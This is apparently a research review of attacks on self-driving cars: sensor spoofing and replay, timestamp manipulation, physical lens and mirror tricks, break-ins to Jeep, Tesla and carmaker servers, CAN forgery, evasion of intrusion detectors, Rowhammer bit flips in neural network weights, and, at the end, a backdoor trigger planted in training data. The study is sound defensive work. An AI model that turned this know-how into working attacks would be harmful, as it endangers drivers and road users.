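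Hallyburton and colleagues tested four designs on recorded driving scenes, 36 from the KITTI dataset and 135 from nuScenes. They counted a scene as unsafe if the attack made the vehicle perceive a danger that did not exist. The table gives the percentage of unsafe scenes, with KITTI first and nuScenes second.

| Attack on the lidar | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
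|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | 97 / 100 | 56 / 36 | 25 / 22 | 3 / 2 |
| Forward replay | 33 / 31 | 44 / 31 | 28 / 17 | 8 / 2 |
| Backward replay | 36 / 32 | 44 / 23 | 17 / 14 | 14 / 2 |
| Object moved | 65 / 67 | 60 / 57 | 35 / 41 | 0 / 1 |
| Object erased | 5 / 5 | 5 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 3 |

Separate tracking works much better than the monitor, though not quite as well as the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction puts the rate of safety-critical incidents below 5% for all attacks, but the two replays still made 8% and 14% of KITTI scenes unsafe. It also says the monitor cuts the success of phantom objects to under 20%, which fits the drop in false tracks to less than 0.1 per frame but not the share of unsafe scenes.

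A bigger problem is that the safety measure counts only false dangers. If the vehicle misses a real car ahead, the scene still counts as safe, which is why the figures for erased objects look so low. On KITTI, both countermeasures made the vehicle several times worse at keeping track of real objects under the erasing attack, which added 0.06 missed objects per frame with ordinary fusion, 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with separate tracking.

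Under both countermeasures, an attacker who controls the lidar can still hide a real car, because they discard an object when the sensors disagree about it. This removes phantoms that only the lidar reports, but also real cars that only the camera still detects. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. A third, independent sensor such as a radar might show which, though the study did not test this. Until a design can resolve such disagreements, the lidar stays in its TCB.

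A compromised sensor may be able to corrupt the driving computer's memory as well as mislead it. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites a flaw in Bosch's sensor software that let a malformed reply from a compromised sensor corrupt the memory of the device reading it. The program that unpacks a sensor's data therefore belongs in the TCB, even if the sensor does not.

### Genuine data at the wrong time

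An attacker can also disrupt fusion by delaying a sensor's data, without changing any pixels or distances. Fusion software typically pairs each camera frame with the lidar sweep whose timestamp is closest, as long as the gap is small enough. If one stream is late but its timestamps look right, the software combines data from two different moments. At ten sweeps per second, a lidar lag of one sweep misplaces a car crossing at 10 metres per second by one metre.

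Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, call their version of this attack DejaVu. It requires access to the vehicle's internal network and breaks at least one of three assumptions:

- **All clocks agree.** Vehicles with automotive Ethernet synchronise their clocks through a protocol called gPTP, which has no built-in authentication. An attacker who imitates the master clock can make a sensor's clock drift.
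- **Each sensor's control unit reports the true time of capture.** A compromised unit can attach a false time to real data.
- **The messaging software delivers fresh data from the real sender.** In its default configuration, ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, lets another program pose as the lidar and resend old sweeps with new timestamps.

Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the mean average precision of car detection, a standard score that reflects both missed and false detections, by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced a standard measure of tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Shahriar and colleagues also carried out the attack with forged timestamps on a network of real automotive Ethernet hardware. In a simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system, replayed data led to collisions and to braking for objects that were no longer there.

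Errors in the camera data barely affected EagerMOT, but the tracking model in the DejaVu tests depended heavily on the camera. A sensor can therefore be inside one vehicle's TCB and outside another's when the two vehicles have the same sensors but different software.

Clocks and timestamps belong in the TCB of any vehicle that combines sensors this way. Timestamps are usually the fusion software's only evidence of when a frame was captured, so whoever controls them can choose which real frames the software combines. The TCB has to include the master clock, the messages that synchronise the other clocks, whatever attaches the time to each frame, and the program that pairs the frames. Perception defences don't necessarily help. For example, Shahriar and colleagues point out that PercepGuard does not check when readings were taken, so it can miss replayed lidar data in which objects still move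 plausibly.

The same team then built a detector, AION, which reduces the reliance on timestamps. As Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, describe it, AION compares the content of the two streams:

1. In training, a neural network learns to give similar numerical summaries to a camera frame and a lidar sweep from the same moment. The penalty for giving similar summaries to a mismatched pair grows with the time between them.
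2. On the road, AION compares recent camera frames with recent lidar sweeps and fills a grid with the similarity scores.
3. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity. If the streams are aligned, this path runs along the diagonal.
4. If one stream lags, the best path leaves the diagonal or its total falls, and AION reports a higher anomaly score.

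AION achieved an AUROC of about 0.95 when only one sensor was out of sync. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attacker manipulated both streams, the AUROC was about 0.92 for most attacks. Shahriar and colleagues report low false alarm rates, but a car needs very low ones, because at ten checks per second a rate of 1% would mean an alarm every ten seconds on average.

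AION also cannot replace a trusted clock. If an attacker delayed the camera and the lidar by the same amount, the two streams would still match, and the best path should stay on the diagonal. The vehicle would then have a consistent but outdated picture of the road. To detect the delay, the driving computer needs a clock the attacker cannot change and a reliable capture time to compare with it.

### Tape over a lens

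The attack by Calipari, Kühr and colleagues is a borderline case for the TCB because the attacker touches the car but leaves all its computers intact. According to their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they altered the view of cameras and lidars with Direction Turning Film, a material that bends light by a fixed angle. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to place the film over the sensor by hand, but that both kinds of sensor are accessible from outside the car.

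The tests included a real autonomous research vehicle. Shifting the view by 20° severely affected camera-based lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's own movement, which could make the vehicle drift into the opposite lane. Object detectors' confidence scores stayed almost as high as before, but the detectors put objects in the wrong places. At 20 metres, a 20° shift moves an object's apparent position nearly 7 metres to the side, or about two lanes. PercepGuard is poorly suited to this attack because it looks for false labels, and here the labels can be correct even though the positions are wrong.

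Threat models differ on whether they cover an attacker who sticks a film on a camera lens. Man and colleagues study interference with the light that reaches a camera, which the film causes, but they also assume tamper-proof hardware, and sticking a film on the lens is tampering. The VOGUES threat model excludes attackers with access to the hardware, so it seems to exclude this attack. The test of Hallyburton and colleagues gives a clearer answer. By that test, the lens is in the trusted computing base (TCB) if altering it alone can send the car into oncoming traffic.

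Protecting a lens takes different methods from protecting a computer, because checking the sensor's software would not reveal tampering with the optics. A person or a device has to inspect the lens itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for an attack that makes a small scratch on the front of a camera. The attacker needs a short time alone with the car, but the scratch affects every later journey. Calipari and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could check its sensor data for physical traces of the film and for scenes that do not make sense.

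### How authenticated sensing works

Authenticated sensing protects data after it leaves the sensor. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the sensor. The driving computer holds either the same key or a public key that can check the sensor's signatures but not create them. With a public key, an intruder who steals the computer's copy still cannot forge frames.
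2. For each frame, the sensor adds its identity, a counter and the time of capture. It then uses its key to compute a tag or signature over all of this data.
3. The network carries the frame and the tag to the driving computer. As with the signed messages of Lampson and colleagues, the network can stay outside the TCB as far as integrity is concerned.
4. The driving computer checks the tag and discards the frame if it does not match.
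5. The computer checks that the frame is fresh. The counter must be higher than the last one accepted, which rules out replays, and the time of capture must be recent, which rules out frames that someone has held back.
6. The perception software receives the frame only after it has passed these checks.

Noori and Shepherd trace the idea of securing sensor readings with trusted hardware to mobile sensing in 2010, when Gilbert and colleagues proposed using a trusted platform module, a standard security chip, to attest to the software that collects and processes readings. In the same year, Saroiu and Wolman examined a design with such a chip inside the sensor itself. Liu and colleagues later included the sensor's settings in what the device attests to, which matters because a changed setting can distort readings as effectively as a false value. TruSense signs readings inside a protected mode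 of the processor. All of these designs except the one with a chip inside the sensor rely on trusted software to collect the readings. A 2026 proposal by Sampaio and colleagues covers automotive sensors but has no prototype.

SensorGuard-RV, Noori and Shepherd's own design, removes most of that software from the TCB. Trusted firmware configures the sensor, then flips a switch that cannot be reversed until the next reset. From then on, only a small fixed circuit can communicate with the sensor. The circuit encrypts each reading and adds a tag, using a key that no software can read. Ordinary software carries the packet to the processor, where a special instruction checks the tag and the counter and releases the reading only if both are valid. A new random number at each start prevents an attacker from replaying packets from before a reset.

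Noori and Shepherd built a prototype with an accelerometer, which measures changes in movement, and compared the prototype with ordinary software on the same processor design.

| | Ordinary software | SensorGuard-RV |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 18,057 | 19,015 |
| Data carried per reading | 4 bytes | 24 bytes |
| Logic blocks used on the chip | 1,954 | 5,104 |
| Estimated power | 118 mW | 368 mW |

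The protected version was slightly faster, probably because a dedicated circuit took over the slow sensor reads. A protected reading took 5,191 processor cycles, or about 52 microseconds, and encryption and decryption took only 30 of those cycles. The main drawbacks were the added chip area and power use. Noori and Shepherd don't compare these figures with earlier designs, which used different hardware and protected different parts of the path.

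The results do not transfer directly to a camera. At four bytes per reading, the prototype handled about 76 kilobytes per second. An uncompressed high-definition camera with two bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second produces about 124 megabytes per second, more than 1,600 times as much. One tag per frame would add almost no data, but the circuit would still have to process every byte in time.

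SensorGuard-RV's protection also starts later on the data path than in the outline above. Its key is in the circuit that reads the sensor, so the sensor and the wires connecting it to that circuit must still be trusted. Its counter proves the order of the readings but not their age, so an intruder can hold back a valid packet and still get it accepted if it arrives before any newer one. Noori and Shepherd leave an age limit to future work, but a vehicle would need one to stop delays like those in DejaVu.

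### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the data came from a device with the right key and has not been changed since it was signed, but it does not show what happened to the data before then. This makes hardware Trojans hard to defend against because, as Hallyburton and colleagues note, they sit inside the usual cryptographic protection. A Trojan that changes the distances before the lidar signs them produces false data with a valid signature.

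| Attack | Does authentication stop it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes a frame on the network | Yes |
| An intruder resends an old frame | Yes, if the computer checks the counter |
| An intruder delays a genuine frame | Only if the computer checks its age against a trusted clock |
| A Trojan alters the data before the sensor signs it | No |
| Film or a scratch changes what the sensor sees | No |
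| A patch or mirror changes the scene | No |

Mirrors are perhaps the clearest example, since the attacker doesn't have to touch the car. In the attack that *MirrorGuard* (2026) addresses, a roadside mirror reflects the lidar's own beams back to the vehicle, and the car brakes for a phantom of itself. The lidar correctly measures how far its light travelled, but the error comes from assuming that the path was straight. Yahia, Alla and colleagues, also at VehicleSec '26, report that a mirror of 0.18 square metres, costing less than $60, could create a phantom that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. Mirrors could also hide real obstacles.

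To detect such a phantom, the vehicle needs evidence about the scene as well as the sender. A thermal camera can provide evidence about the scene because the phantom has no heat signature, although hot weather, rain and dirt on the lens make the camera less reliable. Its frames would also need authentication, since an intruder on the network could otherwise add a fake heat signature.

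## How have attackers reached the computers and networks inside vehicles?

PercepGuard's threat model excludes attackers who break into the CAN bus or the operating system. Security researchers have broken into cars' computers and networks many times, through mobile networks, Bluetooth, tyre sensors and manufacturers' websites. Most could then unlock a car or send messages on its network, but few showed that they could brake or steer it. None of the break-ins described here reached the perception software of a self-driving car.

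### The Jeep Cherokee

In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They entered through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, and replaced the firmware of a chip that linked it to the car's internal networks, which let them send CAN messages. They disabled the accelerator while a journalist was driving on a motorway. At low speed they could also disable the brakes and, in reverse gear, turn the steering wheel. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software, and the mobile operator blocked the connection that the two had used.

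The layout of the Jeep's networks helped its attackers. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) describes a critical CAN bus shared by the brake and engine units, which the head unit connects to through a separate interior bus. A Lexus in the same survey has a central gateway between its networks, where the manufacturer can filter messages.

The Jeep was not self-driving, so the attack did not involve a perception system. The case still supports the main reason Man and colleagues give for their assumption, because an attacker who can disable the brakes does not need to fool a camera.

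### Two routes into a Tesla

In 2024, the security firm Synacktiv broke into Teslas in two different ways at Pwn2Own, a series of contests that pay researchers for previously unknown flaws. VicOne's *Breaking Into Tesla's IVI System* describes one of them, which went through the infotainment system. Synacktiv took over the background program that manages the mobile connection. Tesla had confined this program with several layers of protection, but it still had permission to change network settings. Synacktiv used that permission to forward packets to the security gateway, which separates the infotainment system from the rest of the car. Getting a brake command through the gateway would take a further step.

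Antipov (2026), in *Кто-то ещё управляет вашей Tesla*, describes the other route, which used the Bluetooth link between the Model 3's VCSEC unit and its tyre pressure sensors. The unit also controls access to the car, authorises it to start and can send CAN messages. Its program for registering new sensors had an error in how it assembled a certificate that arrives in pieces, and a false sensor could exploit this to run its own code on the unit. The flaw, CVE-2025-2082, was in code for a type of sensor that was not yet in production. VCSEC also lacked some common protections that make memory errors like this one harder to exploit.

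The owner did not have to press or confirm anything, but the car accepts a new sensor automatically only after driving for more than 90 seconds at 25 km/h or faster, and only if one of its known sensors has gone missing. The attacker has to be within Bluetooth range when the wheels start to turn and stay close during the drive, so a device hidden near the car beforehand is more realistic than an attack on a passing Tesla.

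Synacktiv confirmed that it could send arbitrary CAN messages from VCSEC. Antipov points out that the published material does not demonstrate opening the doors or starting the motor, and showing that the brakes obey such messages would be a further step. Tesla learned of the flaw in March 2024 and fixed it in firmware version 2024.14. Few designers would think to list a tyre-pressure program in the TCB, but, as with the Bosch flaw, the program that unpacks the sensor's data belongs there.

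### Taking over the owner's account

Some attackers don't need to break into the car, because the manufacturer's servers can already send it commands. In *Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry (2026) describe taking over the servers that handle customer logins for two carmakers, which they do not name. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, reports that an administration console on those servers still accepted its default password. Shah and Curry could then log in as any customer whose account the servers managed.

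This gave them whatever the owner's app offers, including the car's location, the door locks, and remote engine start and stop. They tested the complete attack only on accounts and vehicles in the United States. Both companies fixed the flaw within about two hours of the report.

In *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, Shah (2026) describes a separate route through one carmaker's Australian servers, starting with only a number plate. Mascellino notes that Shah does not say whether the company has closed this route. *Hacking Subaru*, by Curry, recounts how the same two researchers found a flaw in a Subaru staff website in November 2024 that let them lock, unlock, start, stop and locate cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. ThaiCERT, a Thai computer security agency, reports that Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

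In all these cases, the car's own computers worked as designed, because they received a properly authorised command. The login server is therefore in the TCB for the policy "only the owner can unlock the car". It may not be in the TCB for the policy on motion, since an owner's app has no controls for steering or brakes. Shah and Curry do not report reaching the update servers, which would be more serious.

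McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that more than a third of software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from apps, websites and cloud services outside the car.

| Case | Entry point | Components crossed | Control at the end | Control of motion shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Mobile network | Head unit, chip linked to the CAN buses | Accelerator; brakes and steering at low speed | Yes |
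| Tesla infotainment, 2024 | Mobile connection program | Infotainment system | Packets to the security gateway | No |
| Tesla tyre sensor, 2024 | Bluetooth | VCSEC unit | Arbitrary CAN messages | No |
| Subaru, 2024 | Staff website | Manufacturer's servers | Locks, start and stop, location | No |
| Two carmakers, 2026 | Customer login servers | Manufacturer's servers | Locks, start and stop, location | No |

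*2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a flaw that affects models from Honda, Toyota and Jeep, among others. Unlocking a car does not by itself let an attacker drive it, but someone who gets into the cabin can reach the diagnostic port, which in many cars connects to the internal network.

PlaxidityX, a cybersecurity company, makes a more serious claim. According to WardsAuto's *hackers expose cyber threats on pre production bev*, its engineers used insecure Wi-Fi to gain control over safety-critical systems in an electric car about to enter series production. The account is the company's own, but if it is accurate, some new designs still have the Jeep's weakness.

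### Why a control unit believes a false message

A CAN message, or frame, contains an identifier, a length, up to eight bytes of data and some check digits. The identifier shows what the data is about, such as wheel speed. As Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security, explain, the frame has no field for the sender. A receiving unit handles it roughly as follows:

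1. It sees the frame at the same time as every other unit, because the bus broadcasts everything.
2. It uses the check digits to detect electrical noise. A forger's hardware calculates correct check digits as easily as anyone else's.
3. It looks at the identifier to decide whether it needs this kind of data.
4. It acts on the data.

Normally only one unit sends each identifier, so a receiver treats any frame labelled "wheel speed" as coming from the brake unit, but it cannot verify the sender. A gateway that filters by identifier cannot do so either, so it passes a forged frame wherever it would pass a genuine one.

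Attackers who reach a vehicle's internal network still have to know what the bytes in its messages mean, which manufacturers usually keep secret. Researchers have worked this out for many vehicle models by recording network traffic and watching what changes, and some have published the results.

Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, divide attacks on the bus into three types. In fabrication, the attacker adds forged messages while the genuine unit keeps sending. In suspension, the attacker silences a unit. In a masquerade, the attacker does both, silencing the genuine unit and sending forged messages in its place with the same identifier and at the same rate, so that only the values appear to change.

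An attacker can also block the bus without impersonating another unit. When two units start to send at once, the frame with the lower identifier goes first, so a flood of frames with very low identifiers delays all the others. Blocking messages in a moving car may be as dangerous as sending a false command, yet Serag and colleagues found that only 5 of 107 papers on defences mainly address availability, while 88 address integrity. Authenticating messages cryptographically would expose many forgeries but would not stop a flood.

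### Newer networks

Carmakers plan to replace the original CAN with faster versions. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the standard for CAN XL, which its researchers expect to become the main network for driver-assistance systems. An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline, or send different information to different systems. The team confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test setup that imitates a vehicle's network.

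Attackers can exploit these flaws in CAN XL only after breaking into the car another way, as in the cases above. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. The researchers proposed changes to the standard that would prevent several of the attacks, and one hardware maker has released a fix for its own device.

CAN XL's basic rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions. Serag and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about three newer networks, including CAN XL. They trace most of CAN's problems to causes common to any shared channel or vehicle, such as every unit being able to read and disturb the others' traffic. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent.

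### False data inside the driving computer

The programs in a driving computer exchange data much as the units on a CAN bus do. In the Robot Operating System and similar frameworks, each program, or module, publishes some types of message and subscribes to others. In *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues call this messaging channel a virtual CAN bus. They studied the driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which use 60 to 80 types of message, each with up to dozens of fields.

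The security extension SROS can restrict which module publishes which message, but each permission covers the whole message. Hong and colleagues found that many modules had more access than they needed. Some received fields they never read, and others could change fields that they only copied from one message to another. An analysis program found 520 cases of unneeded read access and 61 of unneeded write access in Apollo.

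The dangerous permissions are those that let a program write data. For example, Apollo's satellite-navigation driver includes a small program that receives the car's position and copies it into a message that other modules use to convert between coordinate systems. The program never needs to alter the position, but an attacker who controls the program can. Hong and colleagues showed that this could make Apollo lose sight of the vehicle ahead and crash into it, even with the camera, the lidar and the detection network all working correctly. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attack was valid.

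Hong and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled one module and did not break into a car themselves. They argued that drivers for peripheral devices are likely candidates for compromise because Apollo's developers had repeatedly fixed programming errors in them. The Tesla tyre-sensor flaw shows that attackers can exploit such errors in practice, though it was in a different kind of computer.

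Their remedy is to grant permissions field by field. The analysis program uses the source code to identify which fields each module reads or changes, and the messaging software enforces those rules as the car drives. The checks delayed Apollo's control decisions by 8 to 10 milliseconds. Applied to PercepGuard, such rules could ensure that only the tracker can write bounding boxes and only the detector can write labels. That would protect it from a compromised navigation driver but not from an intruder in the operating system, who could change the rules or the messaging software, both of which remain in the TCB.

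Many driving systems may lack even the coarser protection. In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, a security engineer at the self-driving truck company PlusAI, describes a hypothetical system in which any process on the driving computer can send messages to perception, planning and control without authentication. Ma argues that the industry's usual risk analysis would miss this because analysts work from architecture diagrams, and the open channel appears only in the code.

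### What intrusion detection can detect

Man and colleagues leave internal attacks to intrusion detection systems. On a CAN bus, these systems mostly use three kinds of evidence: the timing and order of messages, their content, and physical traits of the signal, such as its voltage, that differ slightly between sending units. The table shows what each kind can be expected to detect.

| Attack | Timing | Content | Physical signal |
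|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages alongside genuine ones | Usually | If the values are implausible | Usually |
| Masquerade by another unit | Rarely | If the values are implausible | Usually |
| False data from the genuine unit | Rarely | Only by comparison with the rest of the car | No |
| Changes to the driving computer's memory | No | Only if they lead to implausible messages | No |

False data from the genuine unit is the hardest attack to detect on the bus. It can be detected only when the values do not fit the car's behaviour, and Serag and colleagues consider modelling that behaviour fully a difficult problem. Physical evidence can also be manipulated. Voltages drift with conditions, so the detector has to keep relearning them, and an attacker can distort the signal during relearning so that the detector accepts a false pattern as normal.

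PercepGuard's most important input beyond the camera is the vehicle's speed, and researchers have recorded attacks on this kind of data. *ATHENA* (2025) describes one in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's ROAD dataset that injects false values for all four wheel speeds. ROAD is among the better public datasets, but according to *CANMentor* (2026), it contains only about three hours of normal traffic and 30 minutes of attacks, and its masquerade attacks are simulated.

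High accuracy can mean little when most frames are normal. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) uses the ROAD recordings, in which 1,501,845 of 1,551,508 frames are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 96.8% of the time. False alarms are also a problem. The recordings of an attack on the engine temperature reading contain 88 malicious frames and 57,932 normal ones. A detector that caught 99% of the malicious frames and wrongly flagged 1% of the normal ones would raise about 87 true alarms and 579 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be real.

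Results also depend heavily on the test data. Koltai and colleagues ran five detectors of different kinds on seven public datasets and found that performance varied significantly between datasets, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a rate measured on one car will hold for another. They had planned to include another published method, but its paper had apparently swapped the counts of correctly identified attacks and correctly identified normal messages, which inflated its scores. The method's developers confirmed the error, but other researchers had already cited the paper widely. An older review that Koltai and colleagues cite found that 86% of detection studies dealt with fabrication and only 7% with masquerades, though more recent studies have turned to masquerades.

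An attacker who knows the detector can lower its detection rate further. Hossain and Moriano tested five machine-learning detectors that classify each frame by its data bytes, and all five performed well on unaltered traffic. The researchers then changed each byte by at most 1 or 5 on its scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes to cause errors. Attempts to cause false alarms mostly failed, but all five detectors missed significantly more attacks. The researchers did not show that every altered frame would still have its intended effect on the car, so the test may overstate what a real attacker could achieve.

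Detection also has to lead to a response, and in a car the response can do harm. Disconnecting a compromised brake unit may be worse than letting it send a few false messages. Ma points out that an automatic safe stop would let any attacker who can trigger the alarm stop the vehicle.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, on their own cars or with permission. The clearest criminal use of an attack on a car's internal network is to steal the car, not to make it crash. Koltai and colleagues cite a 2023 press report that thieves were stealing cars by injecting CAN messages. Serag and colleagues note that an attacker can reach the bus wiring behind a bumper or headlight, so a thief does not need a flaw that can be exploited remotely.

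Mascellino reports that neither account of the server attacks mentions malicious use or whether the researchers looked for any. Ma describes the first serious security incident in a deployed self-driving system as still to come. This lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that such attacks are difficult. Criminals have an obvious reason to steal a car and little to gain from confusing its perception, but a hostile state or a saboteur might have other aims.

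AI has meanwhile made flaws much easier to find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws in software of all kinds had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before. With the total doubled, that share implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700. The figures do not show how many of these flaws affect cars.

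A flaw's effect on vehicles depends partly on how quickly manufacturers can fix it. The two carmakers fixed their login servers in about two hours, while Fiat Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million vehicles. A flaw in a network standard could last even longer, because manufacturers build the standard into hardware that may stay on the road for a decade or more.

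## Can the perception model be altered inside the computer?

None of the break-ins described so far reached a car's perception software, but researchers have altered neural networks on other computers by changing their weights in memory. An attacker could also plant a hidden fault in the network during training, or tamper with the tools that prepare it for the car.

### Why a neural network is hard to trust

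Anderson wanted the trusted mechanism to be small enough for people to analyse completely. The program that runs an object detector may be fairly short, but the detector's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program loads as data. ResNet50, an image-recognition network, has about 23.5 million weights. A reviewer can learn far less from reading a single weight than from reading a line of code.

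A digital signature doesn't solve this problem because, as with signed sensor data, it provides no evidence of what happened before signing. A vehicle can therefore load an authentic copy of a harmful model.

### How memory access can flip a bit

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and when a program reads a cell, the memory activates the whole row. This makes cells in nearby rows lose charge slightly faster. The memory refreshes the charge in every row at regular intervals, at most 32 milliseconds apart in current graphics memory. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

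This is Rowhammer, which Gruss gives as an example of an attack missing from threat models. The attacking program only accesses its own memory, so the operating system has no forbidden access to block. Memory has become easier to disturb. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite studies that needed about 139,000 activations to flip a bit in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4, and only 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Many memory chips now track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number at once, and attackers have learned to exceed it.

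### Why one bit can ruin a network

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit S, five exponent bits E and ten fraction bits M. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

A weight of 0.03125 is 2^−5, so S is 0, E is 10 (01010 in binary) and M is 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit that flips from 0 to 1 | New weight | Change |
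|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.03128 | 0.1% larger |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 0.03320 | 6.25% larger |
| Top exponent bit | 2,048 | 65,536 times larger |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2^16. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With an input of 0.5, the weight's contribution to the sum rises from about 0.016 to 1,024, which outweighs everything else in the sum. Later layers then use the wrong sum. Most weights in a trained network are small fractions whose top exponent bit is 0, so an attacker has many suitable targets.

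### Attacks on real graphics processors

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. They tested four banks, or sections, of the memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. They then placed the weights of five image-recognition networks in the vulnerable memory.

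Flipping a top exponent bit in one weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. Flipping fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to lose more than 99% of the original accuracy on average.

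The attack relied on the card's error correction being off, which is the default. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, which typically let it correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Lin and colleagues concluded that turning error correction on would stop GPUHammer, but would also reduce usable memory by about 6.5% and slow machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. They found no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

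Three attacks from 2026 went further. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take control of the tables that determine which parts of the GPU's memory each program can access. They could then alter a single branch instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut model accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced enough bit flips to defeat error correction.

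| Attack | Hardware | Flips found | Result | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | ResNet50 accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02% | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 25 Nvidia cards | 129 per bank on average | Access to all GPU and main memory | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Few, but enough to alter the memory tables | Accuracy from up to 80% to 0%; control of the whole computer | Off |
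| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | Control of the whole computer | On, for the A6000 |

With error correction on, the GPUThor tests still caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. The missed error was enough to give the attacker full control of the computer.

Storing weights as small integers, known as quantisation, limits the damage from a bit flip. A flip in an 8-bit weight moves its value by at most 128 of its 256 steps. However, quantised networks keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as the constants added to each unit's sum. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) that a random flip in these numbers typically lowered the accuracy of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, by 75 percentage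 points. A random flip in its 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

The CoarseHammer attack targets only the high-precision numbers. The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights. On a real server, the attack cut ResNet50's median accuracy on a ten-category test from 96.1% to 13.4%, close to the 11.2% expected from guessing. The nine other networks ended within 0.3 percentage points of guessing. Keeping a car's weights secret would therefore not protect them from this kind of damage.

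### Has anyone done this to a car?

No known published work demonstrates Rowhammer on a vehicle's driving computer. The closest work is a simulation with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to flip two bits in openpilot's driving network while it drove a car in the Carla simulator. They chose the bits beforehand using the network's weights and recorded driving data, and triggered the flips at dangerous moments, such as when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead.

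Across 400 runs, 24.5% ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision. There were no collisions without bit flips, and flipping randomly chosen pairs of bits caused none either. An attacker who can choose the bits is therefore far more dangerous than a random memory fault. The experiment does not show that anyone could flip those exact bits in a car's memory, because that depends on where the weak cells are.

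An attacker can rent time on the same GPU on a shared server, but in a car they would first have to run a program on the driving computer, for instance by taking over a navigation driver like the one Hong and colleagues studied in Apollo. Someone who already controls the operating system doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can overwrite the weights directly. Rowhammer matters most for an intruder with limited access, such as control of only the navigation driver, because it could let them change weights they have no permission to write.

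### Backdoors planted before signing

A backdoor makes a network behave normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to the backs of some trucks in the training images and labels those trucks "person". The network learns to recognise ordinary trucks but to classify any truck with the square as a person. The manufacturer tests the finished network on ordinary images, finds nothing wrong and signs it.

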